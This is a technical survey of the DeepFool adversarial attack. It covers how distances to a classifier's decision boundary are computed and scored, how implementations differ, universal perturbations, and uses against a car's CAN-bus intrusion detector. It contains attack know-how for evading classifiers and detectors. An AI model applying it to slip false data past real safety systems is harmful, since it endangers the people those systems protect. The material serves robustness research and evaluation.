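Take two classes and let g be the logit gap between them. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, makes the difference between the two probabilities tanh(g/2). This curve is steep near g = 0 and almost flat for large g. Its slope with respect to g is 1/(2cosh²(g/2)), so the first step of DeepFool has length

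tanh(g/2) · 2cosh²(g/2) / ‖∇g‖ = sinh(g) / ‖∇g‖

With logits, the step has length g / ‖∇g‖. The direction is the same, but the step based on probabilities is longer by a factor of sinh(g)/g:

| Logit gap | Probability of the current class | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1,100 |

The toy classifier of dark and light two-pixel images has a logit gap of 5 at the black image, which is at distance 1 from the boundary. DeepFool finds this distance exactly in one step when it uses logits. If it uses probabilities instead, the first step has length 14.8 and changes the label, so the loop stops and returns 14.8 as the distance. This overestimate is worst for confident networks, which would look robust merely because they are confident.

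With three or more classes, the direction of the step can also be wrong, because the probability of each class depends on all the logits. In the three-class example, where class 3 is nearest at distance 1, the same calculation with probabilities gives estimated distances of 3.4 to class 2 and 6.1 to class 3. The algorithm would step towards class 2, land in the region of class 3, and return a perturbation of size 3.4.

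The comment at the top of *deepfool.py* specifies a network that returns its values before softmax. CleverHans, an older library written for TensorFlow, also works on logits, as does the current version of the *Adversarial Library*, released in June 2026. Foolbox uses logits by default and offers cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability, as an alternative. The logarithm removes the distortion that softmax introduces, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

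Papers are less careful in describing which scores DeepFool uses. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses DeepFool to follow the distance to the boundary during training. It defines the network's output as its softmax values and describes the algorithm as linearising the class probabilities. If the code did this, the distances are too long, and the error grows with the network's confidence. If the code used logits, only the description is wrong. Comparing DeepFool distances between papers therefore requires knowing whether each paper used logits or softmax values.

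### Differences between programs

The published algorithm leaves several choices open, and programs have settled them differently. The two whose source code is simplest to compare are *deepfool.py* and CleverHans:

| | *deepfool.py* | CleverHans |
|---|---|---|
| Classes considered | Top 10, ranked once at the start | Top 10, ranked again at every step |
| Maximum number of steps | 50 | 50 |
| Overshoot of 0.02 | At every step, before the label check | Once, after the loop |
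| Safety margin | 0.0001 added to the length of each step | 0.00001 added to each logit gap |
| Pixel range | No limit | Clipped to 0–1 at every step |

On the ellipse, the final length depends on when the overshoot is applied. Under the rule in *deepfool.py*, the program lengthens the running total by 2% at each step, then tests the label and computes the next gradient at that point. The label changes after four steps, at a length of 2.08, including the overshoot. Under the CleverHans rule, with clipping left out, the small addition to the logit gap pushes the fifth point just across the boundary. The program then lengthens the total by 2%, although the label has already changed, and the final length is 2.12.

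The safety margins keep a step from vanishing when the point is almost on the boundary. Mikołajczyk and colleagues warn that the margin of 0.0001 in the official code may make a step too large in some cases. In *deepfool.py* the margin lengthens each step by a fixed distance, which is negligible when the whole perturbation has a length of 0.1 or more and would matter only for inputs extremely close to the boundary.

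Clipping changes the problem that the algorithm solves, because the original definition allows an end point that may not be a valid image. Clipping keeps every intermediate image valid, but the projection formula doesn't account for the pixel limits. It may assign much of a step to pixels that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further, in which case the clipped step falls short of the linearised boundary.

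CleverHans clips the image but keeps the running total of the steps unclipped. If the steps so far have pushed a black pixel to −0.3, the image shows 0. A later step that raises this pixel by 0.2 brings the total to −0.1, and the image still shows 0. The program computed that step from the clipped image, where the same rise would have brought the pixel to 0.2.

The limit of 50 steps seldom matters for undefended networks. Mikołajczyk and colleagues ran the original algorithm with limits of 50 and 1,000, and the average number of steps and average perturbation length differed by no more than the usual variation in their results, about 1%. When a search does reach the limit without changing the label, however, the length of its perturbation is not an upper bound on the distance and should not be included in an average of distances. The opening comment in *deepfool.py* lists the new label and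 the altered image among the results, but this copy returns only the perturbation and the number of steps, so users have to run the network again on the altered image to find out whether the attack succeeded.

Leaving out the failures also has a drawback, since the images on which the search fails may not be typical. Mickisch and colleagues avoided this by adding Gaussian noise to each such image and restarting DeepFool from the noisy version, repeating this until it succeeded, so that every image had a distance. But the search then starts from a different point, so its first step is no longer the shortest way from the original image to a linearised boundary.

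Implementations also differ in how they handle images that the network misclassifies from the start. In the ARES library, thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* returns such an image unchanged, which amounts to a distance of zero. *deepfool.py* follows the original definition and gives it a positive distance. On a network with an error rate of 30%, ARES' convention sets 30% of the distances to zero. ARES also measures distance in ℓ∞ by default, while *deepfool.py* and CleverHans use ℓ2.

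## From distances to a vulnerability score

DeepFool produces one length per image. To turn these lengths into a score for a whole network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each one by the length of the image itself and average the ratios over the test set D:

average robustness = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Here r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for the image x, and both norms are ℓ2. A score of 0.02 means that, on average, a perturbation with one-fiftieth of the image's norm is enough to change the label. A lower score means a more vulnerable network.

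Dividing the perturbation's length by the image's length makes the score independent of the units used for pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, both lengths become 255 times larger and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio can change when preprocessing subtracts a mean brightness, as it does for many networks, because this changes the image's length but not the perturbation's. For example, if a grey image's pixels are all 0.6 and a perturbation changes each of them by 0.006, the ratio is 0.01. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel of the image raises the ratio to 0.06. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the image's length is measured on the same version of the image for both.

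Dark images also weigh more in the average than bright ones, because the same perturbation is a larger fraction of a shorter vector. For the all-black image in the earlier examples, which lies at distance 1 from the boundary, the ratio is undefined because the image vector has length zero.

### The first measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored six undefended networks, two on each of three datasets. For MNIST they trained LeNet and a fully connected network, and for CIFAR-10 a larger LeNet and a deeper design called Network in Network. For ImageNet they scored two pretrained networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, on the validation images. They also ran the fast gradient sign method on all six networks, and the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues on the four smaller ones. The table gives the average robustness according to each method, with the time per image in brackets. The ImageNet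 times were measured on a GPU, and the others on a laptop without GPU acceleration.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
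| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool had the lowest average on every network, so its estimates were the closest on average to the true distances, although later attacks have found shorter perturbations. Its advantage over the penalty method was mostly speed. The penalty method's perturbations were 4% to 30% longer, and each took more than 30 times as long to compute.

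The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's, but some of that gap comes from how the methods were compared. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest step size ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images, then applied it to every image, including those that a much smaller step would have flipped. The table therefore compares roughly a 90th percentile for the fast gradient sign method with a mean for DeepFool. If ten images had distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and both methods measured along exactly the right direction, DeepFool's average would be 0.55, while the common step would have to be 0.9.

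On ImageNet, the two methods give opposite rankings. CaffeNet is more robust than GoogLeNet when measured with DeepFool (0.0027 against 0.0019), but less robust when measured with the fast gradient sign method (0.035 against 0.047). Test error does not predict the DeepFool ranking either. The more accurate network of each pair had the higher DeepFool score on MNIST, but the lower one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

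For the four smaller networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the measurement with ℓ∞ in place of ℓ2, both for the perturbation and for the image:

| Network | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | Fast gradient sign (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 |

The ℓ∞ norm of an image is its largest value, which in a photograph is usually near the top of the scale, so dividing the distances by it changes them little. The score of 0.008 for Network in Network corresponds to changing each pixel by about 2 of 255 brightness levels. The gap between the two methods is smaller here, a factor of 1.9 to 3, as one would expect from a method that moves every pixel by the same amount.

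A footnote in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives the average ℓ2 length of an ImageNet validation image as about 50,000, on the scale from 0 to 255. GoogLeNet's score of 0.0019 therefore corresponds to a typical perturbation length of about 95. GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly over all of them, a perturbation of that length changes each by a quarter of one brightness level, which rounding would remove if the image were saved as an ordinary file with whole-number levels. Real perturbations are uneven, however, and the same length is enough to change 9,000 of the numbers, or 6%, by one full level each, which would survive saving.

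*DeepFool* says that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool a network on ImageNet, which somewhat overstates the result. In the paper's table, the average perturbation has about 1/530 of the image's norm for GoogLeNet and 1/370 for CaffeNet.

### Why scores from different datasets do not compare

LeNet's score on MNIST is about a hundred times GoogLeNet's score on ImageNet. This ratio doesn't measure the networks' relative robustness, because the two measurements differ in much more than the network. For example, the nearest boundary can be with any of 999 other classes for GoogLeNet, compared with nine for LeNet.

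The images also differ in size, and dividing by the Euclidean length of the image cancels one effect of this. Suppose we enlarge every image by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies, and the network begins by averaging each block back into one pixel. The length of the image grows by a factor of b. The smallest perturbation that shifts an averaged pixel by a given amount shifts all b² copies by that amount, so the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation also grows by a factor of b, and the score doesn't change. If scores fall with resolution in practice, the reason must be what networks do with the additional pixels.

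Average robustness does seem to fall as resolution rises. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) took photographs of seeds, photographs of dishes and a set of AI-generated pictures, and shrank each collection to four resolutions between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. They trained separate networks for each resolution, 192 in all, some with a defence and some without. For each network, they estimated the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change was smaller at higher resolutions. Enlarging an image does not by itself affect the mean squared change or DeepFool's ratio, so the trend should appear in average robustness too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the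 architecture of the networks.

Datasets also differ in how far apart their classes are. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. In ℓ∞, the closest pair was 0.88 apart on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. A boundary 0.1 away is close for an MNIST digit, but some traffic signs are less than 0.1 from a sign of another class. No classifier can label the closest two signs correctly and keep both more than 0.035 from its boundary, because the point halfway between them can have only one label.

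Vulnerability scores measured in different norms cannot always be converted into each other by a constant factor. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that, for a linear classifier with two classes, changing the norm multiplies all distances by the same constant, but that this can fail when the boundary is curved. In its example, points around a parabola all have an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it, but their ℓ∞ distances vary. In general, the ℓ2 distance is at least as large as the ℓ∞ distance and can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 388 for GoogLeNet's input.

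Finally, the score depends on whether images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation keep their positive distances, as in DeepFool's definition, or are assigned a distance of zero, as in robust accuracy. Göpfert and colleagues plot the share of vulnerable inputs against the perturbation budget and call the result a "margin curve" under the first convention, where it starts at zero, and a "robustness curve" under the second, where it starts at the ordinary test error.

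The treatment of misclassified images hardly matters on MNIST, where LeNet misclassifies 1% of the digits, but it does matter on ImageNet. If each network's misclassified images have the same average ratio as its other images, setting those ratios to zero lowers CaffeNet's score from 0.0027 to 0.00155 and GoogLeNet's from 0.0019 to 0.0013. CaffeNet's lead then shrinks from 42% to 19%, only because it misclassifies more images.

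### A coarse attack on a changing network

If the dataset, the norm and the treatment of errors are held fixed, the score can show how a change in training affects a network's vulnerability. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used such a comparison to argue that the choice of attack matters. They fine-tuned the Network in Network model on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, with the learning rate reduced by 90%. At several points during fine-tuning, they scored the network with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and divided each score by the same method's score for the original network.

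By DeepFool's measure, the network was less robust after the first pass through the training data. The fast gradient sign method did not detect this drop, and over the whole run it overstated the benefit of the training.

The test was hard for the fast gradient sign method because the network had just trained on that method's examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness. A network can learn to mask its gradients, so that the gradient at the image no longer points towards a useful perturbation. A one-step attack then fails even though the boundary is still close. The guidelines add that the fast gradient sign method was never meant as a strong test and should not be the only one used.

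DeepFool's curve also calls for some caution, because its distances are upper bounds. An upper bound can fall because the boundary has moved closer or because the search has become easier. The experiment shows that the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same network, and DeepFool's are more credible because its perturbations are shorter. But the experiment doesn't establish how much the true distances changed. The guidelines describe DeepFool as useful when applied correctly, but more error-prone than running a gradient attack for many steps.

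### Mean, median and the whole curve

Average robustness is a mean, and a mean can hide a great deal. The full information is in the robustness–perturbation curve. Let d(x) be the distance found for the image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network misclassifies x from the start. The curve is

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε

At ε = 0 it equals the ordinary accuracy, and it steps down each time ε reaches the distance of another image.

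The curve gives both the mean and the median distance. Each image adds 1/|D| to the curve's height at budgets from zero up to the image's own distance d(x), so it adds d(x)/|D| to the area under the curve. The total area is therefore the mean distance. The median is the budget at which the curve falls to one half. DeepFool's score is also the area under a curve, but that curve uses the ratio of perturbation length to image length and starts from the predicted labels.

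Here are three invented models, each tested on five images:

| Model | Distances | Mean | Median | Accuracy at 0.2 | Accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% | 40% |

All three models have the same mean. In model B, one sturdy image offsets four fragile ones in the mean, and the median shows this. The median does not distinguish A from C, although an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could fool C on two images and A on none.

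The mean and the median also react differently when an attack fails. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) averages only over the correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds, on the ground that a failure has no meaningful distance. If the true distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and the attack fails on the last image, the mean falls from 0.32 to 0.225, so the model looks weaker because the attack was worse. The median stays at 0.2 if one counts the failure as larger than the other distances.

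*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the mean or the median as the most useful single number for attacks without a budget, and *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports medians when it compares attacks. But Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, object that a median doesn't show how an attack performs at larger budgets. An attack with a programming error that makes it fail on 40% of the images could still have an ordinary median. The curve would reveal the error by levelling off at 40% instead of reaching zero.

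### Rankings at a single budget

Many papers report neither a mean nor a median, only the accuracy at one budget. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. They found that 12 contained results for a single budget, five used at least two, and only five considered a wide range. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already used curves instead, because accuracy at selected budgets may not fully reflect how a model behaves.

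In principle, the choice of budget can produce any ranking. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, however long, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Their construction needs only points on a line. One classifier has its boundary at the left and the other at the right, each with its own group of points nearby. If the distances from the points to the boundaries alternate between the two groups, a growing budget reaches a point near one boundary, then a point near the other, and the ranking flips each time.

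They also found such changes in real CIFAR-10 networks. They compared an undefended network with four trained for robustness in different ways. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the network with standard adversarial training had the lowest error of the five, at 38%. At 4/255 it was third, at 68%. At 8/255 its error was 92%, the highest of the four defended networks. All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use.

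The July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues shows the same instability on a larger scale. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets, using AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

Comparing models at a single standard budget can mislead, as two CIFAR-10 models show. The first was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations only, and the second against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first had 70.3% robust accuracy and the second had 58.9%. At larger budgets the second had the higher accuracy, and it was slightly ahead over the whole curve.

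To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under a "defense frontier". The frontier is the curve of an imaginary model whose distance for each image is the largest that any model in the pool achieves. This index was 60.4% for the second model and 59.5% for the first. Since the frontier is the same for all models and the area under a curve is the mean distance, the index ranks models by mean distance. Like any mean, it doesn't show whether a model is strong at small perturbations or at large ones, a weakness they acknowledge for the area.

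All 30 models in that study are defended, so its figures do not show how often the order of undefended networks would change. The comparison by Risse and colleagues includes only one undefended network, which was last at all three budgets. Its error was 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. At 4/255 and 8/255, two undefended networks would both have close to zero robust accuracy, even if one had boundaries twice as far away as the other. The standard budgets are therefore a poor choice for such networks, and telling them apart requires much smaller budgets or the distances themselves.

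## What the distance has shown about trained networks

Some uses of DeepFool need accurate distances, but many need only their order to be right. If every estimate is 20% too long, a comparison between two networks or two groups of images gives the same result. The comparison can be wrong if the error is larger for one than for the other.

### The boundary during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to follow the decision boundary during training. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks with the usual cross-entropy loss. Their main results are for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They tracked the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances from 1,000 randomly chosen images to the boundary over 40 epochs (passes through the training data).

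Before training, the images were very close to the decision boundary. Their average distance from it jumped in the first epoch, then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later. It was still falling when the error rates had almost stopped changing. Training and test images were at about the same distance. A fully connected network on MNIST showed the same pattern, with a smaller fall. The abstract also reports the result for CIFAR-10, but according to an appendix, the CIFAR-10 results will appear in a later version.

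Neither overfitting nor limited network size explains the fall well. Overfitting would have raised the test error, but the test error was still improving as the distances fell. The networks also seem large enough to be both accurate and robust, because the distances stayed high when Mickisch and colleagues retrained the same architectures with half of each batch replaced by adversarial examples from PGD. The distances declined only slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose a little on MNIST, where the final ℓ2 average was nearly twice as high as with ordinary training. Mickisch and colleagues leave the cause of the fall open.

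They also found that misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. This comparison relies on DeepFool's convention of giving misclassified images a positive distance. They suggest that because the loss penalises mistakes, training moves the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes over them. These images are then correctly classified but still very close to the boundary, which also lowers the average distance for correctly classified images.

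These findings don't require accurate distances, but they do require DeepFool's error to stay about the same across epochs and groups. If the estimates were 40% too long after the first epoch and 10% too long after the last, the average would fall by 21% even if the boundary had not moved. Mickisch and colleagues call for a check with stronger attacks or verification.

Their code may also have used probabilities instead of logits, which would lengthen the distances most for confident predictions. Networks usually grow more confident as they train, so the true fall in distance would be steeper than the reported one. The gap between correct and misclassified images is less secure, because networks are usually more confident when they are right, so this error could produce part of the gap.

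### Perturbations as training data

Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the original paper for five more epochs, on perturbed images only and at half the learning rate. Average robustness rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network when the images were perturbed with DeepFool, but it fell in some cases when they were perturbed with the fast gradient sign method.

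The two kinds of perturbation also had opposite effects on test error for clean images. LeNet's error fell from 22.6% to 20.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 0.8% on MNIST with DeepFool's perturbations. It rose to 28.6% and 4.4% with the others.

Moosavi Dezfooli's explanation is that the fast gradient sign method changes images too much. A handwritten 1 that is changed enough looks like a 7, so training the network to label it 1 teaches it something false. To test this, he doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training, and the resulting networks were less robust. Training with DeepFool's perturbations therefore depends on their being short.

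Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, though. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues became far more robust by training on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, about three times LeNet's average ℓ∞ distance. The 50% gain was also measured with the same attack that supplied the training images, which tends to overstate a network's robustness, although this problem doesn't affect the test errors.

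### Coarse and fine patterns

The thesis also contains a version of DeepFool that searches only some directions. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and one can ask how long a perturbation must be if it may use only patterns of similar fineness. The change to the algorithm is small. Before computing the distances and the step, it projects each gradient difference w_k onto the allowed directions S. If P is this projection, the estimated distance to class k becomes

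g_k / ‖P w_k‖

The projection shortens w_k, so the distance grows. Projecting onto m random directions out of d keeps, on average, m/d of the squared length, so the distance grows by a factor of about √(d/m). Moosavi Dezfooli used bands of 100 patterns in images of 224 × 224 pixels, for which this factor is about 22. Dividing the measured increase by 22 shows whether a network is more or less sensitive to a band than to random directions.

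For a ResNet-50 tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this ratio rose as the patterns got finer, so coarse changes fooled the network most easily. Some defences, however, try to remove adversarial perturbations as if they were fine-grained noise.

The finding depends only on the order of the bands. Perturbations in the fine bands are long, so DeepFool's linear approximation is probably less accurate there and may overestimate the true distances by more, which could exaggerate the trend. But the perturbations are long to begin with because the gradient is small in those bands.

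### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool finds a different perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation v that changes the label of most images. It has to satisfy two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of all images x

The first condition limits the size of v and the second sets the fooling rate. The algorithm builds v up from the perturbations of individual images:

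1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image x and check whether v already changes its label. If so, skip it.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v. It returns a further perturbation Δv that takes this image across the boundary.
4. Add Δv to v.
5. If v is now too large, replace it with the nearest vector of permitted size. In ℓ2 this means scaling v down to length ξ, and in ℓ∞ it means cutting off every coordinate at ±ξ.
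6. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them, and stop once it is high enough.

Step 5 can undo part of what step 4 achieved, and a change that helps with one image can spoil another, so the algorithm goes through the set several times. Nothing guarantees that it will reach the target. In practice it did so on six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training images, about ten per class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each finished perturbation to the 50,000 validation images, none of which the algorithm had used, and counted how many labels changed:

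| Network | ℓ2 size 2,000 | ℓ∞ size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 here, so an ℓ∞ size of 10 means that no value changes by more than 10. An ℓ2 length of 2,000 is 4% of the length of an average image, and people can hardly see the change. A perturbation of this length is still about 20 times as long as the one DeepFool typically needs for a single image on GoogLeNet.

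A random perturbation of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of the images. Moosavi Dezfooli estimates that a random perturbation would have to be about 20,000 long to fool the network on most images. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal perturbation would have to be roughly that long. So the directions of these boundaries must have a good deal in common.

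The algorithm needs few images to find these shared directions. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives a rate of about 50% for 2,000 images. The solution is also not unique, since shuffling the images produced five perturbations for GoogLeNet that were almost perpendicular to one another.

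A perturbation made for one network often fools another. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of the images, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. On GoogLeNet, most of the perturbed images ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels, which were not set in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

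After VGG-F was retrained for five epochs on a mixture of clean images and images with universal perturbations, a new universal perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of the images, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

The fooling rates don't depend on accurate distances or a correct ordering, because they come from running the network on the perturbed images and counting how many predicted labels change. If DeepFool returns a longer Δv than necessary, the universal perturbation algorithm uses its size limit less efficiently, and a better inner routine might reach a higher rate at the same size, but the measured rate is still correct for the perturbation found. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) constructs universal perturbations from the features a network has learned, without sampling any data. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also covers universal attacks on speech recognition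 and text classifiers.

### A detector for false data in a car

DeepFool works on any classifier with gradients, including ones that do not process images. A car's control units exchange messages over a shared line, the CAN bus, which does not check who sent them. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, to recognise false messages. They took 20 signals from a Kia Soul, such as engine speed and steering angle, cut the recording into 1,894 overlapping ten-second windows, and inserted false values into half of them.

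An attacker with full access to this detector can use DeepFool to adjust the false signals until the detector accepts them as normal. Dang and colleagues modified the algorithm by halving every step and limiting each component of the gradient to between −0.95 and 0.95. Both versions succeeded on 99% of the signals, but the changes reduced the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation from 53.66 to 38.65. The original algorithm's distances were therefore at least 39% too long on average, so they would be a poor measure of this detector's robustness.

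Halving the steps probably accounts for most of the improvement. On the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 from the earlier example, DeepFool's first full step from (1, 0) leads to (2.5, 0), past the boundary at (2, 0). With half steps, the point moves to x₁ = 1.75, then to 1.88, and approaches 2 from inside the ellipse. The final overshoot of 2% then takes it across the boundary, and the perturbation has length 1.02 instead of about 1.5 with full steps.

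DeepFool divides by the gradient's norm, so a large gradient makes the step shorter, and limiting the gradient makes the step longer. Dang and colleagues' reason for the limit is therefore harder to follow, because they worry that very large gradients, a known problem with recurrent networks, make the steps too long. They did not report results for the two changes separately. Their printed listing also adds the step where the projection formula subtracts it, which would double the linearised score instead of bringing it to zero, so the code behind these results presumably differs from the listing.

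The detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 1% under both versions of DeepFool. This drop is measured by counting changed labels, so it does not depend on the distances. After retraining on selected adversarial examples, the detector scored about 99% against both versions. This score is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because DeepFool has no size limit and should eventually flip almost any input. A score of 99% means the search failed or the perturbations were computed for an earlier version of the detector.

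Real attackers may also know much less about the detector. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient-based attacks on several such systems. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector reduced its detection performance by up to 60%, compared with up to 43% for attackers without access to the detector or its training data. When the attacker's knowledge was limited, the perturbation sometimes made the false messages easier to detect.

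### Do images near the boundary get memorised?

A network memorises a training image if it labels the image correctly only because the image was in the training data. The memorisation score is the probability that the network labels the image correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. These scores can help set prices for data, since a memorised image contributes something the rest of the data does not, so a seller might try to raise the scores artificially.

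Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, tested four such attacks, one of which used DeepFool. They expected images close to the decision boundary to be good candidates for memorisation. They first trained a classifier on the data, then used the original DeepFool algorithm, with its 2% overshoot, to move some of the images just across that classifier's boundary. They put these images back into the training set with their old labels and trained again. Since exact memorisation scores require training a great many networks, they used three substitutes that need less computation.

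DeepFool had almost no effect on the three scores, which changed by −0.03 to 0.01 across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house-number photographs in tests with ten altered images and a ResNet-18. The best method raised the scores by 0.20 to 0.79. It replaced each image with its pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse that looks nothing like the original. Starting DeepFool from images that the network was already unsure about helped only slightly.

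This result about an attack holds however accurate DeepFool is. But it is evidence that closeness to the boundary does not cause memorisation only if the perturbed images really end near the boundary. The printed algorithm uses class probabilities, and if the code did too, many images may have ended far beyond the boundary. That boundary is also the first classifier's, and the new round of training can move it.

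### Recovering the original label

A successful minimum-norm attack leaves an image just across the decision boundary, so a second attack may push it back. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) used this to recover the correct label in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. If a separate detector flags an image of a stop sign as adversarial, rejecting the image doesn't tell a self-driving car what the sign was. Their method runs DeepFool on the flagged image to move it away from its current, wrong label, and reports the first new label it reaches.

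The steps of the algorithm stay the same, but the starting point is different, the output is the label, and the length of the perturbation no longer matters. The method also relies on the detector, because an ordinary image put through the same procedure would come out with a wrong label.

Morimoto and colleagues tested seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination. They used only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Applying DeepFool to the attacked images restored the original label in 91% to 100% of cases, usually with a very small second perturbation. On CIFAR-10, images that DeepFool had first altered by an average of 0.196 needed only 0.003 to change label again. On MNIST the figures were 1.801 and 0.317, which suggests that some digits had ended well past the boundary. The recovery rate for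 these MNIST images was 94%, the lowest for any gradient-based attack on that dataset.

The second perturbation does not have to reverse the first, because the method requires only that the first region DeepFool enters is the one with the original label. One of the attacks, LocalSearch, alters a few pixels by trial and error and uses no gradients. On ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations of LocalSearch images were almost perpendicular to the attack's, yet they recovered 98.7% of the labels. A one-step attack with a line search did about as well, so DeepFool's more careful estimate of the distance brought little benefit here.

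The method is less reliable when an attacker chooses the new label. Morimoto and colleagues repeated the test with attacks that aimed for the network's second to fifth choices. When the fast gradient sign method aimed for the second choice on CIFAR-10, DeepFool recovered 97% of the original labels, but it recovered only 27% for the third choice and 12% for the fifth. The images aimed at these lower choices had moved much farther, and another class's region often lay between them and the region of their original class. Iterative attacks produce smaller changes, and for most of them the recovery rate stayed above 75% even for the fifth choice. An attacker who expects this defence could therefore weaken it by accepting a larger perturbation and aiming for an unlikely label.

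## How far the estimate exceeds the true distance

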